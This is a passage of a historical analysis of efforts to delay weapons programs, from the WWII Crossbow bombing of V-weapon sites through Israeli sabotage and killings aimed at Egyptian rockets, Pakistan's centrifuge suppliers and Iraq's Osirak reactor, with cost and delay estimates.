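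Estimates of the delay caused by the raid vary. Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the V-2, put it at four to six weeks, while many British accounts say at least two months. In 1945 the US Strategic Bombing Survey judged that the raid had not been effective, because the V-1 was already in production elsewhere and the V-2 had moved underground. The second reason is mistaken, since V-2 production moved underground after the raid and partly because of it. Gruen's *Preemptive Defense* (1998), a US Air Force history, calls the raid a tactical success and a strategic failure.

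Even the longest of these estimated delays accounts for only a small part of the V-2's lateness. By the summer of 1943, Germany planned to start firing both weapons on January 15, 1944, but the first V-2s were fired almost eight months after that. The January date was probably optimistic. Seven weeks before the raid, the British *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943) expressed doubt that the Germans could yet control the rocket in flight. It suggested that the engineers would prefer to wait until at least 1944, although Hitler wanted to start within months.

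The British official history gives several reasons why the Germans missed their date. Their original plan to assemble rockets at three factories was already failing. The raid on Peenemünde did further harm, as did bombs on Hamburg that accidentally destroyed a factory making launch vehicles. Dornberger still hoped to begin in the spring. But when his men fired rockets with live warheads over land for the first time, many burst before reaching the ground, and he soon had to suspend production. After many experiments, the engineers traced the fault to a weak hull and reinforced it with a steel casing.

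That fault held up the V-2 for most of 1944. If the rocket would have had the same fault without the raid, a delay of a month or two in the autumn of 1943 probably used up time the program had to spare, and the V-2 might have entered service at about the same time anyway. The raid may even have saved some time, because it led Hitler to order most trials moved out of bomber range to Blizna in occupied Poland, where the Germans discovered the fault. At Peenemünde they had been firing out to sea. They would presumably have tested live warheads over land sooner or later, but nobody can say when.

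Politics also caused delays. Gruen attributes a two-month delay in the spring of 1943 to Hitler, who had dreamed that the rocket would never reach England. The historian Michael Neufeld traces that story to Dornberger's memoirs, and Dornberger had an obvious interest in blaming someone else.

### The campaign against launch sites

The rest of the campaign, code-named Crossbow, mostly targeted sites in northern France. In the autumn of 1943, reconnaissance aircraft found dozens of V-1 launching ramps pointing at London. The Allies called the launch sites "ski sites" after the shape of their storage buildings. The Germans finished 22 and started 74 more. They also began building seven enormous bunkers, some with concrete walls up to 30 feet thick. The Allies never established the bunkers' purpose during the war.

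Allied aircraft began bombing the ski sites in December. On Christmas Eve, 670 American heavy bombers dropped 1,700 tons of bombs on 23 of them. Gruen reports that between December 1943 and June 1944 the Allies flew more than 25,000 sorties against V-weapon targets, dropped over 36,000 tons of bombs, and lost 154 aircraft and 771 men. On 107 occasions they inflicted what they called Category A damage, which they thought would take two months to repair. By early May most of the ski sites were in ruins.

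It isn't clear that bombing the launch sites delayed the V-1. The Germans had noticed how vulnerable the ski sites were, and by early February British intelligence knew that the Germans were building simpler ramps with fewer buildings and better camouflage. Most of the V-1s fired that summer were launched from these ramps. Only limited numbers of missiles were available by April, three months after the planned opening date, so until then intact ramps would have had little to launch. The bombing could have caused the remaining delay of about two months, from April to mid-June, but Hitler's wish to save the missiles for one massed attack also explains it. Bombing the sites therefore probably caused a delay of between zero and two months. Allied bombing of German industry in general may also have slowed production of the missiles, but that campaign had other aims.

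Gruen's history is mostly sympathetic to the campaign, but he concedes that the bombing may not have delayed either weapon. He suggests that it helped keep the threat small, which is possible but hard to test because no one knows how many missiles Germany would have fired from undamaged ski sites.

Once the V-1 attacks began, the Allies bombed V-weapon targets much more heavily, dropping almost 23,500 tons on them in the last two weeks of June. In July and August the campaign took about 20 percent of the Allies' heavy bomber effort and about 30 percent of RAF Bomber Command's sorties. The Germans went on firing roughly 100 V-1s a day, and by mid-August the rate was no lower than in June. The rate fell when Allied troops advanced along the coast and captured the launching areas. The V-2 was even harder to stop, because its crews could haul it by trailer to any firm ground and fire it from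 a small portable platform.

By the end of the war, the Crossbow campaign had taken some 69,000 sorties and 122,000 tons of bombs. That tonnage was between 4 and 5 percent of the about 2.7 million tons the Allies dropped in the European war. The 20 percent figure often applied to the whole campaign describes its peak.

The Allies could have bombed the ski sites at less cost. In early 1944 the Americans built copies of the sites at Eglin Field in Florida and bombed them with every type of aircraft they had. They found that fighter-bombers at treetop height did as much damage as heavy bombers, at less cost and risk. The British air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, replied that the tests had been too easy and that real anti-aircraft fire would make low attacks more dangerous. In May four American fighter-bombers each attacked a real ski site, and three of them inflicted Category A damage.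 Bomber Command, which flew almost a sixth of all sorties in the campaign, had not yet inflicted Category A damage on any site. Four aircraft are a small sample, but other mission records supported the same conclusion.

### Production underground

After the Peenemünde raid, the Germans gave up the three-factory plan and put final assembly of the V-2 in tunnels under a hill near Nordhausen, in central Germany. The SS opened a concentration camp there eleven days after the raid to supply the labor. The factory produced its first rockets in January 1944, and Allied bombers never put it out of action.

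Germany adapted very effectively by dispersing the rocket program. In August 1943 the Allies could hope to hit development, testing and part of production in one night. A year later they faced an underground factory, a test range in Poland and mobile launchers, none of which offered a comparable target. The raid delayed the rocket by at most a couple of months and made any later attack on it far more difficult.

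About 60,000 prisoners passed through the camp and its satellites, and some 20,000 died. Not all of these deaths can be attributed to the raid, because the SS had been trying to take over the rocket program since the spring and Germany was already using forced labor at Peenemünde. But the raid hurried the Germans into the tunnels, and the prisoners who had to dig and fit them out that winter lived there in terrible conditions.

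### What each side spent

Historians usually put the cost of the V-2 program at about 2 billion Reichsmarks, or $500 million in wartime dollars. Each V-1 cost roughly 5,000 Reichsmarks, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 for a V-2. For the whole V-1 program, including development and launch sites, $100 million to $200 million seems a reasonable guess. That would bring the total for both programs to $600 million to $700 million.

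Estimating the Allied cost also requires assumptions. If each sortie cost $5,000 to $20,000 and each lost heavy bomber $250,000, the same rates as for the bombing in Norway, the Peenemünde raid cost $13 million to $22 million. Over the whole campaign, heavy bombers flew nearly 37,000 of the sorties, and about 400 heavy bombers were lost. If the smaller aircraft cost half as much to fly and about 1 percent of them failed to return, the campaign cost $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion in total. This excludes reconnaissance, the tests in Florida and the anti-aircraft defenses in England.

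No reliable figure exists for the damage, so the table is based on two assumptions. The first is that the raid on Peenemünde did damage worth between 1 and 5 percent of what Germany spent on the V-2. The second is that the whole campaign did damage worth a fifth of what Germany spent on both weapons, which is probably too high.

| | Peenemünde raid | All of Crossbow |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost, $ million | 13–22 | 400–1,200 |
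| Cost of the program attacked, $ million | 500 | 600–700 |
| Program share | 3–4% | 60–200% |
| Assumed cost of rebuilding, $ million | 5–25 | 120–140 |
| Destruction-to-construction ratio | 0.5–4 | 3–10 |

The ratio for the raid could be above or below 1, but the ratio for the campaign was almost certainly above 1. A ratio below 1 would mean that the bombs destroyed at least $400 million worth of property, more than half of what Germany spent on the two weapons, even though the main V-2 factory kept working.

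If the raid delayed the V-2 by one to two months, each month of delay cost between $7 million and $22 million. But the raid added no delay if the rocket's own faults would have held it up anyway. The attacks on V-1 sites before the bombardment began cost perhaps $100 million to $400 million. Even if they delayed the bombardment by two months, the longest plausible delay, each month cost at least $50 million.

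In November 1944 the British Air Ministry estimated that the summer's V-1 attacks had cost Britain nearly four times as much as Germany. That figure includes damage and lost production in Britain as well as bombing and air defense, so it does not simply compare the cost of destroying the weapons with the cost of building them. But it shows why the V-1 made some sense for Germany, even though it could not hit a target smaller than a city.

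### Whether delay helped Germany

The V-2 made much less sense. Dornberger's original plan was to fire 5,000 a year at England, carrying a little under 5,000 tons of warheads. The Allies dropped more than four times that weight of bombs on V-weapon targets in two weeks. Each rocket also burned four tons of alcohol and could be used only once. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the effort put into V-weapons could have produced 24,000 fighters, which Germany needed most against Allied bombers. On this view, every rocket Germany built helped the Allies slightly, and an attack that led Germany to stop building them would have been a mistake.

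The argument is partly right, but 24,000 fighters overstates the loss, because by the second half of 1944 Germany had more aircraft than it had trained pilots or fuel for. The labor and materials might have gone to something more useful, such as tanks or synthetic fuel, or to another project Hitler favored.

The value of a delay also depended on how it affected German spending. If an attack had led Germany to cancel the V-2, the engineers and materials would have been free for other work. If Germany kept spending and merely got its rockets later, the Allies gained both from the delay in the attacks and from the resources the program used in the meantime. After Peenemünde, Germany kept spending on the V-2 and also paid for an underground factory. So the raid probably didn't help Germany by freeing resources, though largely because Hitler refused to give up on a poor weapon.

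Delaying the V-1 was worth more because Allied troops were going to overrun the launch sites by September whenever the firing started, so a later start meant a shorter bombardment. V-1s killed 6,184 people in Britain, most of them in about eleven weeks. If the Germans could not have made up the lost time by firing faster, each month of delay saved roughly 2,000 lives. But Crossbow bombing also killed about 3,600 French civilians.

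German planners had also hoped that the threat from France would draw Allied bombers away from German industry, and this partly happened before Germany had fired a single V-1 at London. The Americans complained about the diversion. Carl Spaatz, who commanded their strategic bombers in Europe, wanted his aircraft back over German factories, and in April 1944 he worried that he would not have enough left to support the invasion.

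## Attacks on scientists, suppliers and imported technology, 1962–1990

Around 1960, a group of engineers who had built Germany's V-weapons started building rockets for Egypt. Israel tried to stop the rockets by frightening the engineers into leaving. Over the next three decades, other saboteurs bombed firms that supplied Pakistan's centrifuge program, passed flawed technology to Soviet spies and killed the designer of a giant Iraqi gun.

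Foreign scientists and suppliers often live where an attacker can reach them, which makes a program that depends on them look easy to delay. In 1962 Israel could not have bombed a rocket factory near Cairo without risking a war, but its agents could mail a parcel bomb there. However, a country that loses one scientist or supplier may find another, and it keeps whatever the first has already delivered.

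### German engineers in Egypt

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired four rockets and two days later paraded others through Cairo. President Gamal Abdel Nasser boasted that they could reach any target south of Beirut. The display surprised the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which had dismissed earlier reports as bravado. For decades accounts of its response came mainly from journalists' books, as Riegler notes in *Agents, Scientists, and "Death Rays"* (2016). The Mossad has since released its own 184-page history, written in 1982, which Oren describes in *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022).

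Isser Harel, who ran the Mossad, believed that Egypt could not build the rockets without foreign specialists, most of whom were German. His agents opened their mail, burgled offices and sent bombs. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the program in Munich, disappeared. In November a parcel bomb blinded the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, the leading rocket engineer, and another killed five Egyptian workers at the rocket factory. The following February a gunman shot at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, in Lörrach, Germany, but missed. Swiss police then arrested two Mossad agents for threatening the daughter of Goercke, another specialist. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, the scandal threatened Israel's efforts to improve relations with West Germany, so Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion halted the operation and Harel resigned.

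The engineers did not leave at once. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reported that Goercke was one of the first five to go home, some time after the threat to his daughter. Egypt had just approved more foreign currency to expand the work. Most of the important rocket engineers seem to have left in 1964 and 1965, when West Germany was helping them find jobs. The journalist Ronen Bergman, whose account the Jewish Virtual Library follows, writes that nearly all the scientists accepted such offers, "perhaps in fear for their lives".

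That timing suggests the jobs mattered more than the bombs. But they probably worked together, because an engineer who is afraid will accept a lower salary to leave. The Mossad also kept collecting information after Harel lost his post. It recruited Otto Skorzeny, a former SS officer, who ordered an old subordinate guarding the Germans in Egypt to help the Israelis. So it is hard to say how many engineers would have taken the job offers without the threats.

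Egypt's engineers also never developed a reliable guidance system for their rockets. A rocket coasts after its engine stops, and its range grows roughly with the square of its speed at that moment, so a rocket going 1 percent too fast flies about 2 percent too far, or 7 kilometers on a flight of 350. With an ordinary explosive warhead, such a weapon can hit a large city but not an airfield. Israel's Defense Ministry, which was developing its own rockets, was much less alarmed than Harel, and his successor, Meir Amit, thought Harel had overestimated the danger.

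Egypt had no usable missile when it went to war with Israel in June 1967. The V-2 had taken just under two years from its first successful flight to its first attack on London, and at that pace Egypt would have had missiles in mid-1964. Egypt was at least three years late by that standard, but the standard is very demanding, because Germany had spent far more on its rocket and Egypt was also paying for a war in Yemen. The engineers' departure caused some of the delay, but most of them left only around the time the missiles would have been due. The threats alone probably delayed the program by at most a year, and possibly not at all. Oren says that the operation's part in Nasser's failure is far from clear, and the Mossad's own historians were not certain that it had been worthwhile.

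Oren calls the operation hugely expensive but gives no figure. Harel sent burglars, photographers and getaway drivers across Western Europe, where they rented cars and safe houses regardless of cost, while spying on Arab states got lower priority. The teams photographed 30,000 pages of documents in several weeks, and reading them took analysts away from important work. The quarrel with West Germany could have done far more damage. German contacts were secretly helping to pay for Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, so Harel was risking a project that mattered more to Israel than the Egyptian rockets did.

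### Suppliers of Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan relied on foreign parts more than on foreign staff. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and in 1975 he took what he knew about its centrifuges home to Pakistan. His network then bought what Pakistani industry could not make. According to *The New Nuclear Nations* (Spector, 1985), one small West German firm sent 62 truckloads of equipment between 1977 and 1980. The equipment made up an entire plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, and it cost about $6 million.

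Three bombs went off in 1981, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a reconstruction by the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, which used archives and police files. The first damaged the house of a senior employee of Cora Engineering, a Swiss firm, on February 20. The second hit the factory of Wälischmiller in southern Germany on May 18, and the third hit the office of Heinz Mebus, a German engineer, on November 6. The bombs killed Mebus's dog but no people. Dawn's *Mossad targeted Dr Qadeer's associates, says book* puts the attack on Mebus first, but it relies on a 2007 book, and the Swiss newspaper's exact dates look more reliable.

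Callers speaking English or broken German threatened other suppliers, and sometimes told them to record the threat. An unknown group that said it opposed nuclear weapons in South Asia claimed responsibility for the bombings. The Mossad is the main suspect. The best evidence comes from Siegfried Schertler, who owned the valve maker VAT. He told the Swiss police that an employee of the Israeli embassy in Germany, who called himself David, had urged him to give up the nuclear business and switch to textiles. Israel had a motive, and writers also blame it for killing people connected with Iraq's reactor at about the same time. But an embassy employee's advice does not prove that his government planted bombs, and India had at least as strong a reason to fear a Pakistani bomb. The Swiss historian Adrian Hänni thinks the Mossad was probably involved but says there is no "smoking gun".

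The bombs came after suppliers had already delivered equipment for the enrichment plant. In August 1980, the State Department's *Paper on Activities by Swiss Firms* reminded the Swiss government that Cora had delivered a complete system for feeding uranium gas into the plant. VAT had told Swiss officials in October 1979 that it would accept no more orders, but the Americans suspected that it or people connected with it were still supplying valves in May 1980. An unidentified Swiss company had also provided 500 rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. By December 1981, Israeli sources believed that about 1,000 centrifuges were running at Kahuta, the main plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax*.

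Whether Pakistan was late at all depends on which forecast one chooses. In June 1981 American intelligence thought that Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test before 1983. That December, American sources told The Christian Science Monitor that Pakistan needed at least another decade to get its centrifuges working properly. In 1986 the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that Pakistan was enriching uranium to a level high enough for "one or more nuclear devices", in a memorandum that appears in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Pakistan therefore seems to have been up to three years late by the first forecast but five years early by the second. Khan later claimed that Pakistan had been ready to test at short notice by the end of 1984, but he tended to boast about his work.

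Even if Pakistan did lose two or three years, the bombings were only one of several causes. Centrifuges are difficult machines, and West Germany had needed 20 years to master them. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Pakistan ignored the warning, but its wish to keep American aid may have slowed the program for a while.

Diplomacy is a stronger rival explanation. From November 1978 the United States sent about 300 formal messages asking other governments to block particular sales. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* includes the arms control agency's report on this effort, which credited the tighter controls with a "two-year delay" in enrichment. The agency had taken part in the effort, so its estimate may be too high. But the report is dated August 14, 1981, less than six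 months after the first bombing, so nearly all of the delay it describes must have happened before the bombings could have had much effect.

The bombings did not end the trade. Mebus met Khan's group again in 1987, this time with an Iranian delegation. In 1985, according to the State Department's *Export of Uranium Enrichment equipment to Pakistan* (1985), Pakistani agents were looking for aluminum tubes in West Germany, although German officials found that nothing had been delivered. Jungle World reports that the head of a German research laboratory admitted in court that he had helped ship nuclear goods worth 20 million marks to Pakistan between 1984 and 1987. Jerenberg's *Israel tried to stop Swiss, German firms* calls the campaign of bombs and threats unsuccessful. The campaign may have delayed Pakistan by a few months while buyers replaced a nervous supplier, but Pakistan's timetable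 shows no such delay.

### Flawed technology for the Soviet Union

The American operation against Soviet technology theft relied on the Soviets to steal sabotaged technology and take it home, not on intimidation. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB directorate that collected Western technology, gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents. The French called him Farewell. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981, and the Americans learned from the documents what the Soviets had already stolen and what they still wanted.

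In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an economist on the National Security Council staff, proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States let the KGB obtain some of the items on its list after engineers had altered them to pass inspection and fail later. Weiss wrote in the CIA's in-house journal in 1996 that doctored computer chips had ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines had gone into a gas pipeline, and false plans had disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

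Vetrov's documents certainly existed, and Western governments used them to expel Soviet spies. France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. The evidence for the doctored goods is weaker. Weiss was in a position to know, and the CIA published his article, but he was describing the success of his own plan. He didn't give enough detail for anyone to check which chips failed, when, or how long the repairs took.

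The famous story of a pipeline explosion comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force who had worked with Weiss. Reed wrote that the CIA had planted faulty control software in a Siberian gas pipeline. According to him, the software reset the pumps and valves in the summer of 1982 until the pressure burst the pipe, and American satellites detected an explosion equal to three kilotons of TNT. Weiss had died in 2003, so nobody could ask him about it.

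Several things count against the story:

- Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no explosion, and it is hard to see why he would have left out the most spectacular result of his own operation.
- The big export pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, which many retellings name as the target, was still under construction in 1982. A pipe without gas in it cannot explode in this way, so the story would need a different pipeline.
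- Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, told The Moscow Times in 2004 that the only such explosion he knew of in 1982 took place in April, that poor construction had caused it and that nobody was hurt. He had his own reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB.
- No satellite data, Soviet accident report or American operational record has appeared to support Thomas Reed's account.

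An explosion somewhere in Siberia in 1982 is quite believable, and its claimed size is not a good reason to doubt it. About three kilometers of a large high-pressure pipeline hold enough gas to release three kilotons of energy when it burns, although most of that energy would normally go into a long fire rather than a sudden blast. But an explosion would be weak evidence of sabotage, because Soviet pipelines were dangerous even without it. In 1989, gas from a leaking pipeline near the city of Ufa exploded as two trains passed, killing 575 people. The software story rests on one man's memoir and is probably untrue, at least as he told it.

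The delay caused by the operation as a whole cannot be calculated. The export pipeline was delivering gas to France by early 1984. If it was late, the open American embargo on pipeline equipment from December 1981 to November 1982 is a more obvious cause than secretly flawed turbines. For Soviet weapons, there is no public record of when they were ready to compare with when they would have been ready without the sabotage.

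Weiss also reasoned that if the Soviets discovered the trick, they would start to distrust everything their spies had stolen. A buyer who knows that one chip in a hundred is bad, but not which one, has to test all hundred, and the testing could easily cost more than the damage from the bad chips. There is no public evidence of how much testing the Soviets did, or how many good designs they threw away.

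### Gerald Bull and the Iraqi supergun

Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, spent much of his life trying to launch satellites from guns. In the 1960s one of his guns fired a projectile 180 kilometers high, but the governments backing him lost interest. In 1988 Iraq agreed to pay for a much larger gun, with a 156-meter barrel and a one-meter bore. His company in Brussels ordered the parts from ordinary engineering firms across Europe, which believed or pretended to believe that the barrel sections were pipes for a petrochemical plant.

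On March 22, 1990, a gunman killed Gerald Bull, the engineer designing a giant gun for Iraq, outside his apartment in Brussels. The killer left about $20,000 in cash on the body, which makes robbery unlikely. Nobody has stood trial for the murder. Most writers suspect the Mossad, mainly because Bull was also helping Iraq with its ballistic missiles. Missiles on trucks were a real danger to Israel, whereas the gun could not move and would have been slow to reload. Iran, which had just fought an eight-year war against Iraq, also had a motive.

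Less than three weeks later, British customs officers seized eight barrel sections at the port of Teesport. Other countries, including Italy, Greece and Turkey, stopped more parts in the following weeks. British firms had made 52 sections, enough for two guns, and had already shipped 44 of them. Iraq never completed a full-size gun, and United Nations inspectors had the parts destroyed after the Gulf War of 1991.

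The killing and the seizures both hurt the project, but the seizures alone would probably have stopped it. Bull's company collapsed after his death, and Iraq had nobody else with his experience. But his design was finished and most of the barrel had arrived, so another engineer might have managed the assembly if customs officers had not been holding the remaining parts. Officials could also have seized the parts without anyone killing Bull. One of the British manufacturers had become suspicious in 1988, and a member of parliament had passed its concerns to the government, which let the work continue.

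Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and four days later the United Nations banned nearly all trade with it, so Bull's death and the seizures denied Iraq at most about four and a half months of further imports. If Iraq had used those imports to finish the gun, it would have been an easy target for coalition aircraft in January 1991, because the barrel was fixed against a hillside. Killing Bull probably made almost no difference to what Iraq could do in the war. If the purpose was to stop Iraq's missiles, it failed, since Iraq fired about 40 of them at Israel the following winter.

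### When reliance on foreigners is a weakness

Attacking a supplier works best before delivery. Egypt's engineers were still struggling with guidance when they left, so Egypt lost expertise it badly needed. But Cora's feed system was already in Pakistan when the bomb went off, and Iraq already had most of the barrel for its supergun. Before anything has arrived, however, an attacker often doesn't know which suppliers are important. The Mossad, for example, learned how far Egypt had progressed by watching a parade.

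How easily a program can replace what it loses matters just as much. Few people in the early 1960s had designed the guidance for a large rocket, and most of them had good jobs in richer countries. Pakistan's needs were easier to meet, because vacuum valves and electrical parts have many civilian uses. When British and American manufacturers stopped selling it inverters, which keep centrifuges spinning at a steady speed, its agents bought components through small shops in Montreal. Spector reports that Canadian police caught the tenth shipment after nine had got through. A buyer who loses one shipment in ten needs to order only about 11 percent more to make up the loss. The arrests hurt the program more than the lost goods did, because they closed the Montreal route.

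Buying people off is attractive because nobody dies and the target has little to complain about. It suited the engineers in Egypt because their number was limited and most would be glad of a respectable job at home. Paying suppliers to stop selling would be much less promising. If a government had offered money to every firm willing to sell valves to Pakistan, more firms would have offered to sell them in order to be paid to stop.

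Threats should work best on a company with many other customers, because losing one buyer does it little harm. VAT said it was leaving the Pakistani market more than a year before the first bombing, when it had faced only official pressure. A dealer who makes his living from such sales has more to lose by stopping. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who bought parts for Khan, ignored repeated warnings from his own government, which could do nothing while the parts were not on its export control list. The police arrested him in 1984 after customs officers, who were in a labor dispute, opened every package instead of the usual few and found a mislabeled instrument.

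This applies only while a country needs foreign help. Iran had trained its own nuclear scientists by the time assassins began killing them in 2010. Cutting off supplies can also make a country self-sufficient sooner. One aim of the American export campaign was to force Pakistan to make its own parts, because it would do so slowly. Pakistan was slow, but it learned how to make them, and Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

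## Iraq's reactor and its later program, 1979–1991, with Syria in 2007

Iraq relied on foreign suppliers even more than Pakistan did, because it bought a whole nuclear reactor from France. Israel tried sabotage and probably murder to stop the project, then openly bombed the reactor in June 1981. Several historians now doubt that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb, and some think it brought one closer, though advocates of bombing nuclear plants have cited the strike as a success ever since.

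In 1974 Iraq asked France for a gas-cooled graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. France refused and instead offered a 70-megawatt research reactor, which it called Osirak. Italy sold Iraq laboratories with "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians could separate plutonium from used fuel. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly that the French deal was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Israel therefore had good evidence that he wanted a weapon, but much less evidence of how far the reactor could help him build one.

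### Sabotage and killings, 1979–1980

On April 6, 1979, seven explosive charges went off in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, where the reactor's core was stored before shipment. A previously unknown "French Ecological Group" claimed responsibility, but most writers blame the Mossad. JTA's *No Clue As to Identity of Saboteurs of French Nuclear Plant* reported that the equipment would take two years to rebuild, and Time's *Attack* later reported that delivery was in fact delayed by two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) puts the setback at six months.

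The shorter figure fits the other dates better. According to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, France had delivered the reactor by July 1980, only 15 months after the explosion. Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, an account by a former Israeli intelligence analyst, says that the French repaired the damaged core instead of making a new one. It adds that Iraq hesitated before accepting the repaired core, and that Israel sent Saddam messages to encourage his doubts. Even six months may overstate how much the explosion delayed the reactor's start, because workers near Baghdad were still putting up the building.

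In June 1980 someone killed Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist with a senior post in Iraq's program, in his Paris hotel room. According to Ford, in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, he had come to oversee the first shipment of reactor fuel, and the only witness, a prostitute, was murdered within a month. The press blamed the Mossad, but the French authorities were not convinced. The fuel reached Iraq within weeks, so the killing caused no visible delay. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* counts three murdered scientists and concludes that their deaths made no material difference.

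Threats may have achieved more. In August 1980 three bombs exploded at the Italian company supplying the hot cells, and employees of the French contractors received letters threatening to kill them unless they left Iraq. Israel Defense reports that enough of them went home to stop work for several months. But Iraq went to war with Iran that September, and Iranian aircraft soon bombed the nuclear complex, though they hit only secondary buildings, so French workers had good reason to leave even without the letters.

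Israel Defense argues that the delay from La Seyne was valuable because it gave Israel time to receive the right aircraft. Israel's first F-16s arrived in July 1980, well ahead of schedule, because an Iranian order had been canceled after the revolution there. Israeli intelligence expected the reactor to start up by July 1981, and the government wanted to bomb it before then to avoid spreading radioactive material. If the sabotage gained six months, the deadline without it would have been about January 1981, three months after the cabinet approved an attack. The pilots might have been able to attack by then, but with much less time to train.

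### The strike on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s flew more than 600 miles to the reactor, staying about 150 feet above the desert for much of the way. Each carried two unguided 2,000-pound bombs. Planners had calculated that eight hits would destroy the reactor, and 14 of the 16 bombs hit it within 80 seconds. The Iraqi anti-aircraft gunners were at supper with their radars switched off. The attack killed a French technician and up to ten Iraqis, and all eight aircraft returned.

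Israel suffered little diplomatic harm from the attack. The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, and the United States suspended deliveries of F-16s but resumed them on September 1. Iraq was already fighting Iran and was in no position to start a second war.

The CIA's June 1983 assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, called the damage a significant setback but judged that Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed. Iraq also still had about 12 kilograms of French reactor fuel that the bombs had missed. The fuel was enriched to 93 percent and therefore usable in a weapon.

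Israel claimed at the time that it had set Iraq back by at least a decade. Reiter reports that in 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at as many as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 war, thanked Israel afterwards for making that war easier.

### What the reactor could have produced

Osirak was a poor source of plutonium because its highly enriched fuel contained very little uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium. Iraq would have had to place natural uranium in or around the core to catch spare neutrons, but the ordinary water in the reactor pool absorbed many of them. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium this could have yielded. The last column of the table converts these estimates into numbers of bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb.

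| Estimate by | Plutonium per year, kg | Years to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 | 8 |
| Iraqi program, 1979 | 2 | 4 |
| French | 4 | 2 |
| Israeli | 8 | 1 |
| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 | 0.3 |

The Congressional Research Service thought that making enough plutonium for one bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years, longer than any of these estimates. Tamsett, who defends the strike, gives a figure of 25 kilograms a year, which is clearly too high. A natural-uranium reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so it would have to run at about 70 megawatts for a full year to make that much. Osirak was a different kind of reactor and could run at only 40 megawatts with its heavy-water attachment. The CIA thought that surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but that inspectors or the French would almost certainly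 notice.

The more important dispute is whether inspectors or French technicians would have noticed Iraq making plutonium. Reiter points out that making enough for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as they reported anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine replies that IAEA inspections were worthless because Iraq could veto inspectors it disliked and choose which buildings they saw. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980. The agency also failed to discover Iraq's secret program later in the decade.

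That later failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the secret work took place where Iraq admitted no inspectors, while Osirak was a declared reactor where many French engineers worked. The French were a better safeguard than the IAEA, but Iraq had agreed to their presence only until 1989. If it had then sent them home and started making plutonium at its own estimated rate, it would have had about 4 kilograms by early 1991, half of what a bomb needs, provided it had saved enough fuel.

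It is also uncertain how firmly France would have acted to prevent military use of the reactor. François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981, had told the Israeli opposition leader Shimon Peres that he would remove the reactor's military potential, but then decided that the existing contract bound him. After the strike, France said any rebuilt reactor would get only "Caramel", a new fuel enriched to about 7 percent and useless for a bomb. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on this without the strike, but he has no direct evidence, and neither do those who credit Israel for the change.

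### Whether the strike strengthened Iraq's effort

The case that the strike on Osirak backfired rests largely on the testimony of Iraqi scientists. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the strike set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. On her account, Iraq's earlier effort had little direction or organization. In the International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience, so that it could later run a more suitable reactor without inspectors, and never meant it to supply plutonium for weapons.

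Saddam's treatment of his best physicist supports her argument. Jafar Dhia Jafar was in prison when Israel attacked, because he had protested against a colleague's arrest. Saddam would probably not have kept him there if he had been in a hurry for a bomb. In September 1981, according to Jafar's memoir, Saddam brought him back and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins.

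The Iraqis also told UN inspectors that the bombing had led them to start secret enrichment, according to Physics Today. They had an obvious reason to say this, since it made the program look like self-defense. Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons well before the strike. Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003 show him telling aides so between 1978 and 1981. Reiter, relying on the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza, writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon in December 1979. The strike therefore did not give him the ambition, but it plausibly persuaded him to fund a separate organization to pursue it.

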